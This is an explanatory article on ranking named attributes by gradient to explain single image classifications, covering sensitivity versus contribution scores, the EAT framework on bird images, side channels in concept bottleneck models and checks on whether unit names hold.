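# Ranking named attributes by gradient to explain a single classification

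## What it means to rank attributes by gradient

Ranking attributes by gradient is a way to explain why an image classifier gave a particular image its label. It requires a classifier with an intermediate layer whose units have readable names, such as "yellow throat" or "hooked bill". A program computes how strongly each named unit bears on the chosen class's score for that image, sorts the units by that number, and presents the top few as the explanation. For example, the explanation might be that a bird got its label because of its yellow throat and black mask. This takes little computation, but the list needs careful interpretation because two common ways of computing the number can rank the same attributes quite differently.

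### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers made up of units. Each unit has a numerical value, its activation, which depends on the activations in the previous layer. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last produces one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax usually converts the logits into probabilities. The layers between the pixels and the logits are called intermediate layers, and in most networks nobody chose what their units should represent.

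The gradient of a logit with respect to an intermediate layer is a list of derivatives, one for each unit in the layer. Each derivative is the ratio of the change in the logit to a tiny change in that unit's activation, with the image and the layer's other units held fixed. If the derivative is 2, adding 0.01 to the activation adds about 0.02 to the logit. If it is negative, raising the activation slightly lowers the logit. Backpropagation, the same algorithm that supplies derivatives during training, computes the entire gradient in one backward pass.

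One reason to differentiate the logit rather than the probability is that softmax makes each probability depend on every logit, so the probability of "sparrow" can rise just because the logit of "finch" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images that a network would score highly for a given class. The images were less clear when they used probabilities.

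### Attributes, and a dataset of birds

An attribute is a named property that a person can understand and, ideally, check by looking. Much of the literature uses the term "concept" instead. Attributes work well for bird species because species often differ in small ways that have names, and field guides already use such attributes to explain identifications.

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, introduced CUB, which has become the standard test bed. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups; the group for belly colour has 15. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, marked the attributes and the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph.

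The labels for these 312 attributes are rough. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a single worker judged the attributes of each photograph. Many later studies use a version with only 112 attributes, in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels. The voted labels match the individual judgements on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Some of the mismatches are errors, but others occur because the photograph hides a feature that the species label records, such as leg colour. An attribute label in CUB may therefore describe the species and not the photograph, which is awkward when someone presents it as the reason for one photograph's classification.

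### Explaining one prediction

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the model as a whole. It also allows for explanations in between, which cover a group of similar inputs.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, using the lengths and widths of petals and sepals. In general, the classifier depends mostly on petal size, but the explanation differs between individual flowers. A *setosa* flower's petals are too small for *versicolor*, while a *virginica* flower's are too large. Averaging these two explanations partly cancels their directions.

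The same gap exists between the derivative for one image and a summary of derivatives over many. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) computes the derivative of a class logit toward a concept for each image of the class, then reports the share of those images for which the derivative is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that a share near 1 means the concept's influence on the class is mostly positive. A share of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether stripes contributed much to the classification of a particular zebra image.

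### From pixels to named units

Baehrens and colleagues took gradients with respect to input features that already had meanings, such as petal length. In a photograph the input features are pixels, which mean nothing individually. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel and displayed its magnitude as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change to the pixel would change the logit most. Such maps tend to be noisy. Two related techniques, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, alter the gradient on its way back through the network and give finer pictures, but the pictures look nearly the same whichever class one picks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) criticized this in *Grad-CAM* and took the gradient at a later layer. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each a grid of one channel's activations across the image.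 Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the logit at every position in every map, averages over positions to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero. This gives a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used most. An earlier method, class activation mapping, gave similar heatmaps, but unlike Grad-CAM it worked only for networks that average their feature maps immediately before the softmax.

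Grad-CAM's weights rank units, but the units have no names. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, represents a named concept as a direction in a layer and takes the derivative of the logit along that direction. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) uses Grad-CAM's averaged gradients to measure each neuron's importance and learns a linear mapping between those importances and written attributes, so that names can be attached to neurons after training. In *Where is the Model Looking At?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the network itself predicts named attributes, and the gradient of the class score with respect to those attributes is used to explain single classifications of birds, aircraft and scenes.

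Named attributes can identify which property influenced a classification, while a heatmap shows only where in the image the influence came from. The Grad-CAM paper acknowledges this limit in its own example of a cat, where the heatmap easily finds the animal but doesn't make clear why the network chose the label "tiger cat" in particular. Similarly, heat over a bird's throat could reflect the yellow color, some streaking, or the edge of the mask above it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this in sparse autoencoders, which are networks added to a model to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. It found pairs of features that respond to nearly identical images and regions but represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density.

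Zhang and colleagues observe that people who see a saliency map usually finish the explanation themselves by naming what the bright part contains. A ranked list of attributes supplies those names. A heatmap marks only a place, so a list that includes "yellow" can be wrong in a way the heatmap cannot. The list also omits the location unless someone adds it back. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) combines ranking with location. It sorts a layer's channels by their relevance to one prediction, draws a separate heatmap for each, and shows example images from which the viewer can work out what the channel responds to. In one picture of a tabby cat, the top two channels carried 6.1% and 5.4% of the relevance in the region of interest, so even in a well-made ranking, much of the relevance may be spread across entries below the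 first few.

### A bird with three attributes

Suppose the attribute layer has just three units, and for some photograph their activations are 0.9 for yellow throat, 0.8 for black mask and 0.05 for hooked bill. The logit of the predicted class is

$$z = 2 \times \text{throat} + 1 \times \text{mask} + 4 \times \text{bill} = 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.8.$$

The raw gradient score for each unit is the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit, which equals the unit's coefficient. Multiplying this score by the unit's activation gives the gradient-times-activation score.

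| Attribute | Activation | Raw gradient score | Gradient-times-activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow throat | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Black mask | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hooked bill | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |

The raw gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the logit would change if an attribute changed. The hooked bill ranks first because its gradient is 4, so an extra 0.1 of hooked bill would add 0.4 to the logit, twice what the same increase in yellow throat would add. But this bird has almost no hook on its bill, so "because of the hooked bill" would be a poor explanation of its label. Gradient times activation measures contribution, which is how much each attribute added to the score. Of the 2.8 points this bird scored, 1.8 came from the throat and 0.2 from the bill. Someone who wants to alter the classifier's output needs the sensitivities, but someone who asks why this bird got this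 label almost always wants the contributions.

Ranking by activation alone is also unreliable, even though it happens to give the right order here. A fourth unit, "black eye", with activation 0.95 and a weight of zero would top the list but have no effect on the logit. Something similar occurs in practice. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output, and multiplies gradients by activations to find the second group.

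*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same reversal with two investments. Over ten years, the first returns 1.05 times the sum put in and the second returns 10 times. An investor who puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second ends up with $105,000 and $10,000. The next dollar should go into the second investment, which has the higher sensitivity, but the first contributes more to the final total. The paper calls sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, which is confusing because both scores concern a single prediction and so are local in the usual sense.

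In a large network, counting activation as well as sensitivity can change the ranking almost completely. Gu and colleagues picked the 128 sparse-autoencoder features to which a chosen target was most sensitive, and 96.0% of them were inactive throughout the image region under study. For one target, the features that ranked second and eighth when activation was counted ranked 146th and 203rd by sensitivity alone. When the researchers perturbed the features, the set picked by sensitivity produced a somewhat larger response to small perturbations, but its response levelled off sooner as the perturbations grew, as one would expect from a score that describes small changes. The target in these tests was another autoencoder feature, not a class logit, so the 96% figure may not hold for bird species.

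Raw gradients have another weakness as explanations of a single image, which is that they can vary little from one image to the next. In the three-attribute classifier, they are 2, 1 and 4 for every bird photograph. Gradients in deep networks are less fixed, but the 2018 neuron-importance study found that they ranked neurons similarly for images of the same class. Across 10,000 images of animals, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class and 0.076 between images of different classes. The researchers suggest that this happens because a network whose units are either off or linear is itself linear over whole regions of its input, and images of one class often share a region, where their gradients are identical. A ranking by raw gradient may therefore reflect the class much more than the particular photograph. Multiplying each gradient by the activation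 makes the ranking depend more on the photograph.

Both scores rest on the same piece of calculus, the first-order approximation. Write $a_i$ for the activation of attribute $i$ and $d_i$ for a change in it. Near the current activations, the logit behaves roughly like a linear function:

$$z(a + d) \approx z(a) + \sum_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}\, d_i.$$

The raw gradient scores are the coefficients in this sum. The gradient-times-activation score comes from choosing the change $d_i = -a_i$, which sets attribute $i$ to zero. The approximation then predicts that the logit will fall by $a_i \,\partial z/\partial a_i$, so the score estimates what the attribute contributed compared with its absence. But the approximation is only reliable for small changes, and going from 0.9 to 0 is a large one. Ancona and colleagues show that the error arises because the score uses only the derivative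 at the input's current value, while the true drop in the logit from setting that input to zero equals its value times the *average* derivative between zero and that value.

For the three-attribute bird, the derivatives are constant, so the estimate is exact. This changes if yellow throat stops mattering once it is clearly present, for example if the classifier replaces 2 × throat with 4 × throat up to an activation of 0.5 and a flat 2 beyond it. At an activation of 0.9, the derivative is then zero, and so is gradient times input. Throat drops to the bottom of either ranking, although removing it would lower the class score by 2 points. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use gradient times input in *ConceptM3oE* to score named tissue features such as necrosis. They describe it as a local linearization and say that measuring the effect of removing a feature would take an intervention.

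## A complete procedure from image to ranked attributes

The three-attribute bird example gave the activations and weights. A working system has to get those numbers from a photograph and then turn them into a sentence. Xu and colleagues built a system that does both, called the "explainable attribute-based multi-task" (EAT) framework. Part of EAT's class score doesn't pass through the attributes, which limits what its ranking can explain. Many later systems have the same problem, and researchers have since found ways to measure it.

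### From photograph to class score

EAT splits an ordinary image classifier into two parts. The first turns the image $x$ into a set of features, $v = f(x)$. The second turns the features into a score for each class, $c_p = g_c(v)$. Together, the two parts are the original network, and EAT treats their scores as preliminary.

The model also has one small classifier per attribute, $a_i = g_a^i(v)$. CUB requires 312 of them, each a four-layer convolutional network like the class predictor. They all take the same features as input, so training them also changes the features that the class predictor receives. Xu and colleagues wanted this change to reduce reliance on the background, a goal largely separate from explanation. Bird classifiers often rely on leaves and branches because species tend to appear in their usual habitats, and features that can detect a yellow throat should concentrate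 more on the bird. This argument is weakened by the fact that EAT gives every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, so any background that identifies the species also predicts its attributes.

EAT then classifies the image a second time, using the attributes. It converts each attribute prediction into a row of $D$ numbers, an embedding, and stacks the rows into a matrix $E_a$. It converts the preliminary class scores into one more row, $E_p$. An "integrated classifier" $g_i$ reads the whole stack, which has 313 rows for CUB, and produces a second set of class scores:

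$$c_i = g_i([E_a; E_p]).$$

The final scores are a weighted sum of the two sets:

$$c = \lambda\, c_p + \eta\, c_i.$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are constants between 0.5 and 1.5, which the researchers chose separately for different datasets and base networks. Training penalizes errors in the final class scores and the average error across all the attribute predictions. The paper doesn't make clear whether the class scores are logits or probabilities. Logits are the more natural reading, because probabilities combined with these weights usually wouldn't add up to 1.

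### From class score to sentence

The explanation comes from a module with the name "embedding attention reasoning". It takes the final score of the predicted class and computes the gradient with respect to the attribute embeddings:

$$W = \frac{\partial c}{\partial E_a}.$$

$W$ has one row per attribute and one column for each number in an embedding. Adding up a row gives the attribute's score,

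$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{D} W_{ij},$$

and the three attributes with the highest scores go into the sentence. For one Common Yellowthroat they were a yellow throat, grey underparts and an "all-purpose" bill. For a picture of a bridge they were "transporting", leaves and still water.

EAT also draws a heatmap for each listed attribute by tracing that attribute's prediction back to the pixels. For an image of an IL-76 aircraft, the heatmaps for the swept wing and the engines highlighted the correct parts, but the one for "aspect ratio" wrongly highlighted the tail. Xu and colleagues attribute this error to "aspect ratio" being too abstract.

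Adding up a row is a consequential choice. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and two rows of $W$ look like this:

| Attribute | Row of $W$ | Sum | Length of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow throat | (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Rounded wing | (1.0, −1.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 1.5 |

EAT ranks the throat far above the wing, although the wing's gradient is more than twice as long (length is the square root of the sum of squares). The sum of a gradient's components measures how fast the class score would rise if all three numbers in an embedding rose together, and for the wing the first two effects nearly cancel. Raising the first number by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 would add 0.21 to the class score for the wing but only 0.07 for the throat. Which kind of change corresponds to a rounder wing depends on the embedding's coordinates, which EAT does not fix.

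Xu and colleagues call $s_i$ a contribution score, but it is a raw gradient summed over the embedding. An attribute the bird lacks can therefore reach the top three, as the hooked bill did earlier.

### Results on birds, aircraft and scenes

Xu and colleagues tested EAT on the CUB, SUN and Aircraft-17 datasets. SUN has 14,340 images of 717 kinds of scene, and Aircraft-17 has 1,945 overhead images of 17 aircraft types. They built EAT on five base networks for CUB and Aircraft-17, and on four of those networks for SUN. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of network and dataset.

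For CUB, they also measured how much the network focused on the bird. They made a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class and divided its average value over the bird's pixels by its average value over the background.

| Base network (CUB) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with EAT | Foreground ratio alone | Foreground ratio with EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.33% | 71.05% | 3.36 | 5.27 |
| ResNet18 | 75.35% | 77.58% | 3.44 | 5.39 |
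| ResNet50 | 83.27% | 83.96% | 3.70 | 6.04 |
| PnasNet5 | 84.60% | 85.10% | 3.95 | 6.35 |
| DFL | 85.82% | 86.17% | 3.89 | 6.21 |

The shift toward the foreground is large and consistent. The accuracy gains on CUB are small for the better networks, and the ResNet50 gain is hard to interpret because the paper gives 83.96% in the main results but 84.66% in a later discussion of misclassified birds, for what appears to be the same system. This 0.70-point difference is slightly larger than the 0.69-point gain over plain ResNet50.

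Both measurements, accuracy and foreground ratio, test the training scheme by comparing the full system with an untouched base network. The full system differs in both its shared features, which must also serve the attribute classifiers, and its extra classification step, which takes the attributes as input. The change in features alone could account for the improvement, so both measurements could rise even if the integrated classifier made no use of the attributes.

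The attribute predictions were right 91.15% of the time on CUB with ResNet50. If a species has about one attribute from each of CUB's 28 groups, a classifier that always answered "absent" would do almost as well, since it would be right on 284 of the 312 attributes, or 91%.

The evidence for the ranking consists of selected examples. Many look sensible, such as a yellow throat for the Common Yellowthroat, but a list of each species' best-known features would look just as sensible. Xu and colleagues did not test whether removing the top attributes lowered the class score, or compare their ranking with a random one.

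### The path around the attributes

The preliminary score $c_p$ comes directly from the image features. It enters the final score as the term $\lambda c_p$ and also through the row $E_p$, which the integrated classifier takes as input along with the attributes. Both are bypasses, paths by which the image affects the class score without passing through the attribute layer.

The direct path disappears from the explanation entirely. Since $c_p$ does not depend on the attribute embeddings, its derivative with respect to them is zero, and

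$$W = \frac{\partial c}{\partial E_a} = \eta\,\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial E_a}.$$

Some invented numbers show how bad this can get. Let $\lambda$ and $\eta$ both equal 1, and suppose EAT has to choose between two species:

| | Common Yellowthroat | Wilson's Warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary score $c_p$ | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated score $c_i$ | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Final score $c$ | 8.0 | 5.5 |

EAT picks the yellowthroat, ranks the attributes by their effect on the 2.0 score, and gives the bird's yellow throat as the reason for the classification. But the integrated classifier scored the warbler slightly higher. The yellowthroat won by 2.5 points because $c_p$ scored it 3.0 points higher, and the explanation leaves out $c_p$.

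Even the 2.0 doesn't come entirely from the attributes. If blanking out $E_p$ would lower it to 1.2, then the attributes alone contributed only 1.2 of the 8.0 points, or 15%. In the earlier three-attribute classifier, they contributed 100%, because the logit had no other inputs.

The ranking does not show how much the attributes contributed to the prediction. Suppose we cut $\eta$ in a trained EAT model from 1 to 0.01 and changed nothing else. As long as the predicted class stayed the same, every $s_i$ would shrink a hundredfold and their order would not change. The sentence would therefore be the same, even though the prediction would hardly involve the attributes. EAT's actual weights stay between 0.5 and 1.5, which rules out a weight as small as 0.01, but the weights alone don't determine the shares, because one set of scores may be much larger than the other.

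### Measuring how much goes through the attributes

A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because it predicts named attributes first and then predicts the class from them alone. This usually makes it less accurate, because a list of attributes rarely captures everything that distinguishes the classes. Many designs therefore add a path that bypasses the attributes, usually called a "side channel".

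Saralajew and colleagues check for a bypass with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a trained model's attribute scores. If the probe identifies species much less accurately than the model does, the model must be getting information from somewhere other than those scores. They tested concept embedding models on CUB. These models compute a score and a vector for each attribute from the image, then predict the class from the vectors. With species-level labels, the model was right 76.9% of the time and the probe 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the gap grew from 7.2 points to 15.3. A second probe that read the vectors recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy, so the vectors contained the missing information. For ordinary concept bottleneck models, the gaps were 3.6 and 1.0 points, and the researchers note that part of this may come from fitting the probe after training.

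A small gap doesn't show that the model relies on the attributes, however. If the attributes and the bypass are each enough to identify the species, the probe will do as well as the model regardless of which one the model uses. Disabling the bypass is a more direct test. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the bypass with a value that doesn't depend on the image, such as an average over the training set, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. In the example above, giving both species the same $c_p$ would change the prediction from yellowthroat to warbler.

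Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the attributes were the digits themselves, which made the side channel unnecessary. They also trained a linear model to judge whether celebrities in photographs were young. Many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed side-channel units. A ranking restricted to named attributes would have left those units out and moved attributes with smaller weights up. When they added a training penalty for relying on the side channel, the large weights moved to attributes such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

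Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduce a measure of the share itself, concept channel importance:

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \frac{\phi_{\text{attributes}}}{\phi_{\text{attributes}} + \phi_{\text{side}}}.$$

Each $\phi$ is the amount by which a channel reduces the model's average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. This amount depends on whether the other channel is already available, so the method averages the two cases. Suppose the loss is 5.0 with neither channel, 1.0 with the attributes alone, 3.0 with the side channel alone and 0.5 with both. The attributes reduce the loss by 4.0 if they are added first and 2.5 if they are added second, for an average of 3.25. The side channel reduces it by 2.0 or 0.5, for an average of 1.25. CCI is 3.25/(3.25 + 1.25), or 0.72.

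Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, the point at which both channels matter equally. When CCI is near zero, changing the attributes has no effect on the predicted class, so ranking them would be pointless. To keep CCI high, they randomly switch off the whole side channel during training. Models they trained with the side channel almost always on fell below 0.5, while their own model reached 0.96 on CUB.

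A high CCI can still mislead. Another of their datasets has small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight attributes that cannot separate all of them. A T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt all have the same two attributes, "clothes" and "tops". A linear classifier given the true attributes gets only 60% of the pictures right, while the full model gets 92%. Shuffling the side channel's values among the test pictures lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, compared with about 1 on CUB, yet CCI was 0.80. For a T-shirt, a ranking with "tops" first would be accurate about the attributes but wouldn't explain why the model didn't choose "pullover".

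CCI is an average over a whole test set, while an attribute ranking explains one prediction. The share for one prediction is easy to calculate if the class score is a plain sum. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a language model this way. Just before its output, the model represents the text as the sum of known concepts with names, unknown concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the logit of any word splits exactly into these three parts. Each known concept's term is its activation times a fixed coefficient, which makes it a gradient-times-activation score with no approximation error. The other two parts show how much of the logit the named concepts leave unexplained.

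EAT allows half of this, because the term $\lambda c_p$ is available for every image and printing it next to the sentence would take no extra work. Separating $E_p$ from the attributes inside the integrated classifier is harder, because that classifier is nonlinear and can combine them in any way.

### Ranking the nodes of a concept graph

In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) remove the path that bypasses the units and rank the units with a different score. They cut each image into overlapping patches and run every patch through a frozen network. They then factorize the patch features to find between 6 and 16 recurring visual patterns, and each pattern becomes a node in a graph. For a new image, each node holds an average of the patch features, weighted by how strongly each patch matches the node's pattern, with weak matches counted as zero. A small network passes information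 between the nodes, averages them and predicts the class.

The score of node $v$ is the size of the gradient of the predicted class's probability $p$ with respect to the node's features $h_v$:

$$S_v = \left\lVert \frac{\partial p}{\partial h_v} \right\rVert_1.$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The explanation keeps the three nodes with the highest scores. For the two invented rows above, this rule scores the throat 1.1 and the wing 2.3, which reverses EAT's order. Positive and negative values no longer cancel, but the score loses its sign, so a node that lowers the probability can rank as high as one that raises it.

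All information that reaches the class passes through the nodes. People name each node only afterwards, by looking at the patches that match it best, and the names are loose, such as "lesion-boundary-like". Each node also carries the full features of its patches, including colors and textures that its name doesn't mention. Unnamed information therefore still reaches the class, but through the nodes rather than around the attributes as in EAT.

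Unlike EAT's ranking, this one has been tested. Hossain and colleagues set the nodes to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area is smaller if the prediction weakens sooner. On four datasets, three of skin lesions and one of vehicles, it was 10 to 16 points smaller than with a random order. Restoring the nodes in ranked order also did better than restoring them in a random order, by 5 to 10 points.

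Random order is a weak baseline, though, especially on PH2, a set of 200 skin images. On average, only 2 of the 10 nodes were active there and the rest were already zero, so most deletions in a random order change nothing. Ordering the nodes by activity alone, without the gradient, would have been a stronger baseline.

If the average is two active nodes per image, at least about a third of the images must have fewer than three. For those images, a top-three list has to include at least one pattern that the model did not detect.

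## Giving units names and checking that the names hold

A program can rank the units of an attribute layer correctly and still give a false explanation, because a unit named "yellow throat" may respond to something else. Unit names come from labels, a formula, or a person looking at examples, and these sources require different amounts of work and fail in different ways. One common failure is hard to notice because attribute accuracy can still be around 95%.

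### Training units on labels

The most direct method is to train one unit per attribute on images that people have labelled. Concept bottleneck models get their names this way. An encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into predicted attributes $\hat c = g(x)$, and a second network $f$, the head, turns those into a predicted class $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the pair. In independent training, the encoder learns from the attribute labels and the head learns from the true attributes, so the head never sees the encoder's output until both are finished. In sequential training, the head learns from the finished encoder's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing

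$$\lambda\, L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).$$

Here $c$ and $y$ are the true attributes and class, $L_c$ penalizes wrong attributes, $L_y$ penalizes wrong classes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the loss does not train the units to match their names. Even if $\lambda$ is large, $L_y$ rewards the encoder for putting any information that helps identify the class into the units, whether or not it fits their names.

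Labelling takes the most work. Labelling every photograph in CUB for 312 attributes takes about 3.7 million judgements, while labelling each species once takes 62,400, which makes species-level labels tempting. Xu and colleagues covered 1,945 aircraft images by filling in 408 entries, one for each pairing of 17 aircraft types with 24 attributes, and finished within a day.

Some attributes need no labels because a formula can measure them. A program can count the yellow pixels in a region, or the edges that run at a certain angle. The name "share of yellow pixels" is true by construction. The name "yellow throat" can still be wrong, because the program must first find the throat, and a white throat in evening sunlight may count as yellow. Many entries in a field guide, such as an "all-purpose" bill, have no obvious formula. The classifier also has to take the measurements as inputs, as the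 iris classifier did with petal lengths. If a program computes them alongside an ordinary image network, the class score doesn't depend on them, so there is no useful derivative to rank.

### Naming the neurons of a finished network

Selvaraju and colleagues attach names after training, with a method they call Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT). They start from a network that already classifies some bird species. For each training photograph, they compute a vector $\mathbf{a}$ holding the gradient-based importance of every neuron in one layer. They pair it with the species' attribute list $\mathbf{k}$ and fit a matrix $W$ that predicts importances from attributes, by minimizing

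$$1 - \frac{(W\mathbf{k})\cdot \mathbf{a}}{\lVert W\mathbf{k}\rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine distance, which is zero when the predicted and actual vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths.

A second linear map, fitted in the opposite direction, turns importances into attribute scores. To explain a prediction, the method feeds in the importance vector for that image and lists the $k$ attributes that score highest. To name a single neuron, it feeds in a vector with a 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others, and takes the top attribute. Naming neurons this way requires no labels beyond the species lists. However, the map was fitted to importance vectors in which many neurons matter at once, and a vector with a single 1 is unlike any of these.

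On CUB, the listed attributes included an average of 83.9% of each image's true attributes. This measures whether the explanation describes the bird correctly, not whether those attributes influenced the network. Someone who copied the species' attribute list without running any network would score 100%. A longer list also scores higher, because the measure has no penalty for wrong entries.

The result is also partly circular. NIWT is meant to recognize new species from descriptions alone, and the explanations are for these new classes. To add a species, the method predicts neuron importances from the species' attribute list, then adjusts the new class's weights until the network's actual importances match. The second map then turns those importances back into attributes. Recovering most of the list may therefore show little more than that the two maps roughly undo each other. Among the misclassified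 birds, Selvaraju and colleagues found neurons that responded to yellowish areas in general rather than to the body part in their names.

### Directions and sparse features

A name can also belong to a direction in a layer instead of a single unit. To make a concept activation vector for "yellow throat", one runs photographs of yellow throats and a second set of random photographs through the network up to the chosen layer. One then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the unit vector that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the yellow throats. The network needs no retraining, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reports experiments with as few as 30 example images, so this takes much less work than labelling a dataset.

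For one image with activations $\mathbf{h}$ in that layer, the score is the directional derivative of the class logit $z$:

$$S = \nabla z(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \mathbf{v}.$$

The raw gradient score for an attribute is the dot product of the gradient and the attribute's direction vector. If the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If a different set of example photographs had given the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score would be 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The two vectors are only 16 degrees apart, but using the second could move the attribute several places up the ranking.

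Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, because the linear classifier will always find some boundary. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* guards against this by retraining each vector, typically 500 times, against new sets of random images. It keeps the attribute only if the share of the class's images with a positive derivative differs reliably from one half. This test applies to the whole class, so an attribute can pass even if its score for a single photograph varies widely between retrainings.

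Even a stable vector can have the wrong name, because it captures whatever the example images have in common. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. If most of the example images of yellow throats show small birds among leaves, the vector may partly represent "small bird among leaves". Contrasting yellow throats with yellow breasts instead of random photographs would give a narrower vector, and the paper recommends such comparisons for closely related attributes.

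Sparse autoencoders need no examples at the start, because people name their features, called latents, afterwards by looking at the images that activate them most. Naming takes more work as the number of latents grows. In *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 615 active latents per CUB photograph for one autoencoder and 95 for another.

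Many latents don't fit a single name. Alshami and colleagues took the 15 images that activated each latent most, compared the regions responsible, and flagged the latent if those regions fell into visibly separate groups. On everyday photographs, the test flagged 33% to 62% of the latents in three autoencoder models. These shares depend on how separate the groups have to be, but the measure correlated moderately (0.51) with the judgements of 45 people.

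Even an accurate name describes only what activates a latent. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on questions it had answered correctly. Turning off the ten latents with the highest activations left 92% of the answers exactly right, while turning off the ten with the highest gradient-times-activation scores left 51%. The most active latents, which a person would naturally name first, were often not the ones that mattered to the answer.

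### Units that recite the species

If every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, as in EAT, a network can recognize the species, even from the background, and then output the attributes that go with it.

Such a network would score very well. Suppose it identifies 70% of species correctly, and that when it is wrong, the species it picks shares 85% of its attribute labels with the right one. Its attribute accuracy is then

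$$0.70 \times 100\% + 0.30 \times 85\% = 95.5\%.$$

This network's yellow-throat output was a result of its species classification, so the explanation "it is a Common Yellowthroat because it has a yellow throat" reverses cause and effect.

Xu and colleagues describe this order when they discuss scenes. They write that some scene attributes, such as "business", are not visible in the picture, so the network needs to predict the category first to infer them. They use this to explain the lower attribute accuracy on scenes, but it also undermines using those attributes to explain the category. The same problem arises with birds whenever a photograph hides an attribute, such as the black head in one of the paper's misclassified photographs of a Baltimore Oriole.

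An ordinary test set cannot reveal whether a model is reciting a species' usual attributes if the test labels also come from the species. A better test uses images in which an attribute differs from the one usual for the species. For *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made synthetic bird images with one attribute replaced by another, such as a familiar species with the wrong breast colour. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The best concept bottleneck model scored 45.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

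On ordinary CUB photographs, human annotators agreed with the attribute labels 82.5% of the time, while models reached up to 96.7%. Because the labels are species-level, a model that matches them this much more often than people do is probably using the species to infer attributes that the photograph doesn't show.

Scores are much lower against CUB's labels for individual photographs. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, scored 13 concept bottleneck models against those labels by average precision, which is high when a unit gives larger values to photographs that show the attribute than to those that don't. A perfect ordering scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of photographs that show the attribute. The nine models that learn from human attribute labels scored between 23% and 32%. Part of the drop from 95% occurs because average precision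 gives no credit for the many easy "absent" answers, and part because the individual labels are rough. Even so, it would be hard to defend a claim about one bird's throat based on these units.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a unit's value contains information beyond the attribute it is named for, whereas recitation concerns how the unit arrives at its value. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the attributes. Joint training can make the "tumour grade" unit encode some information about spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change that information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

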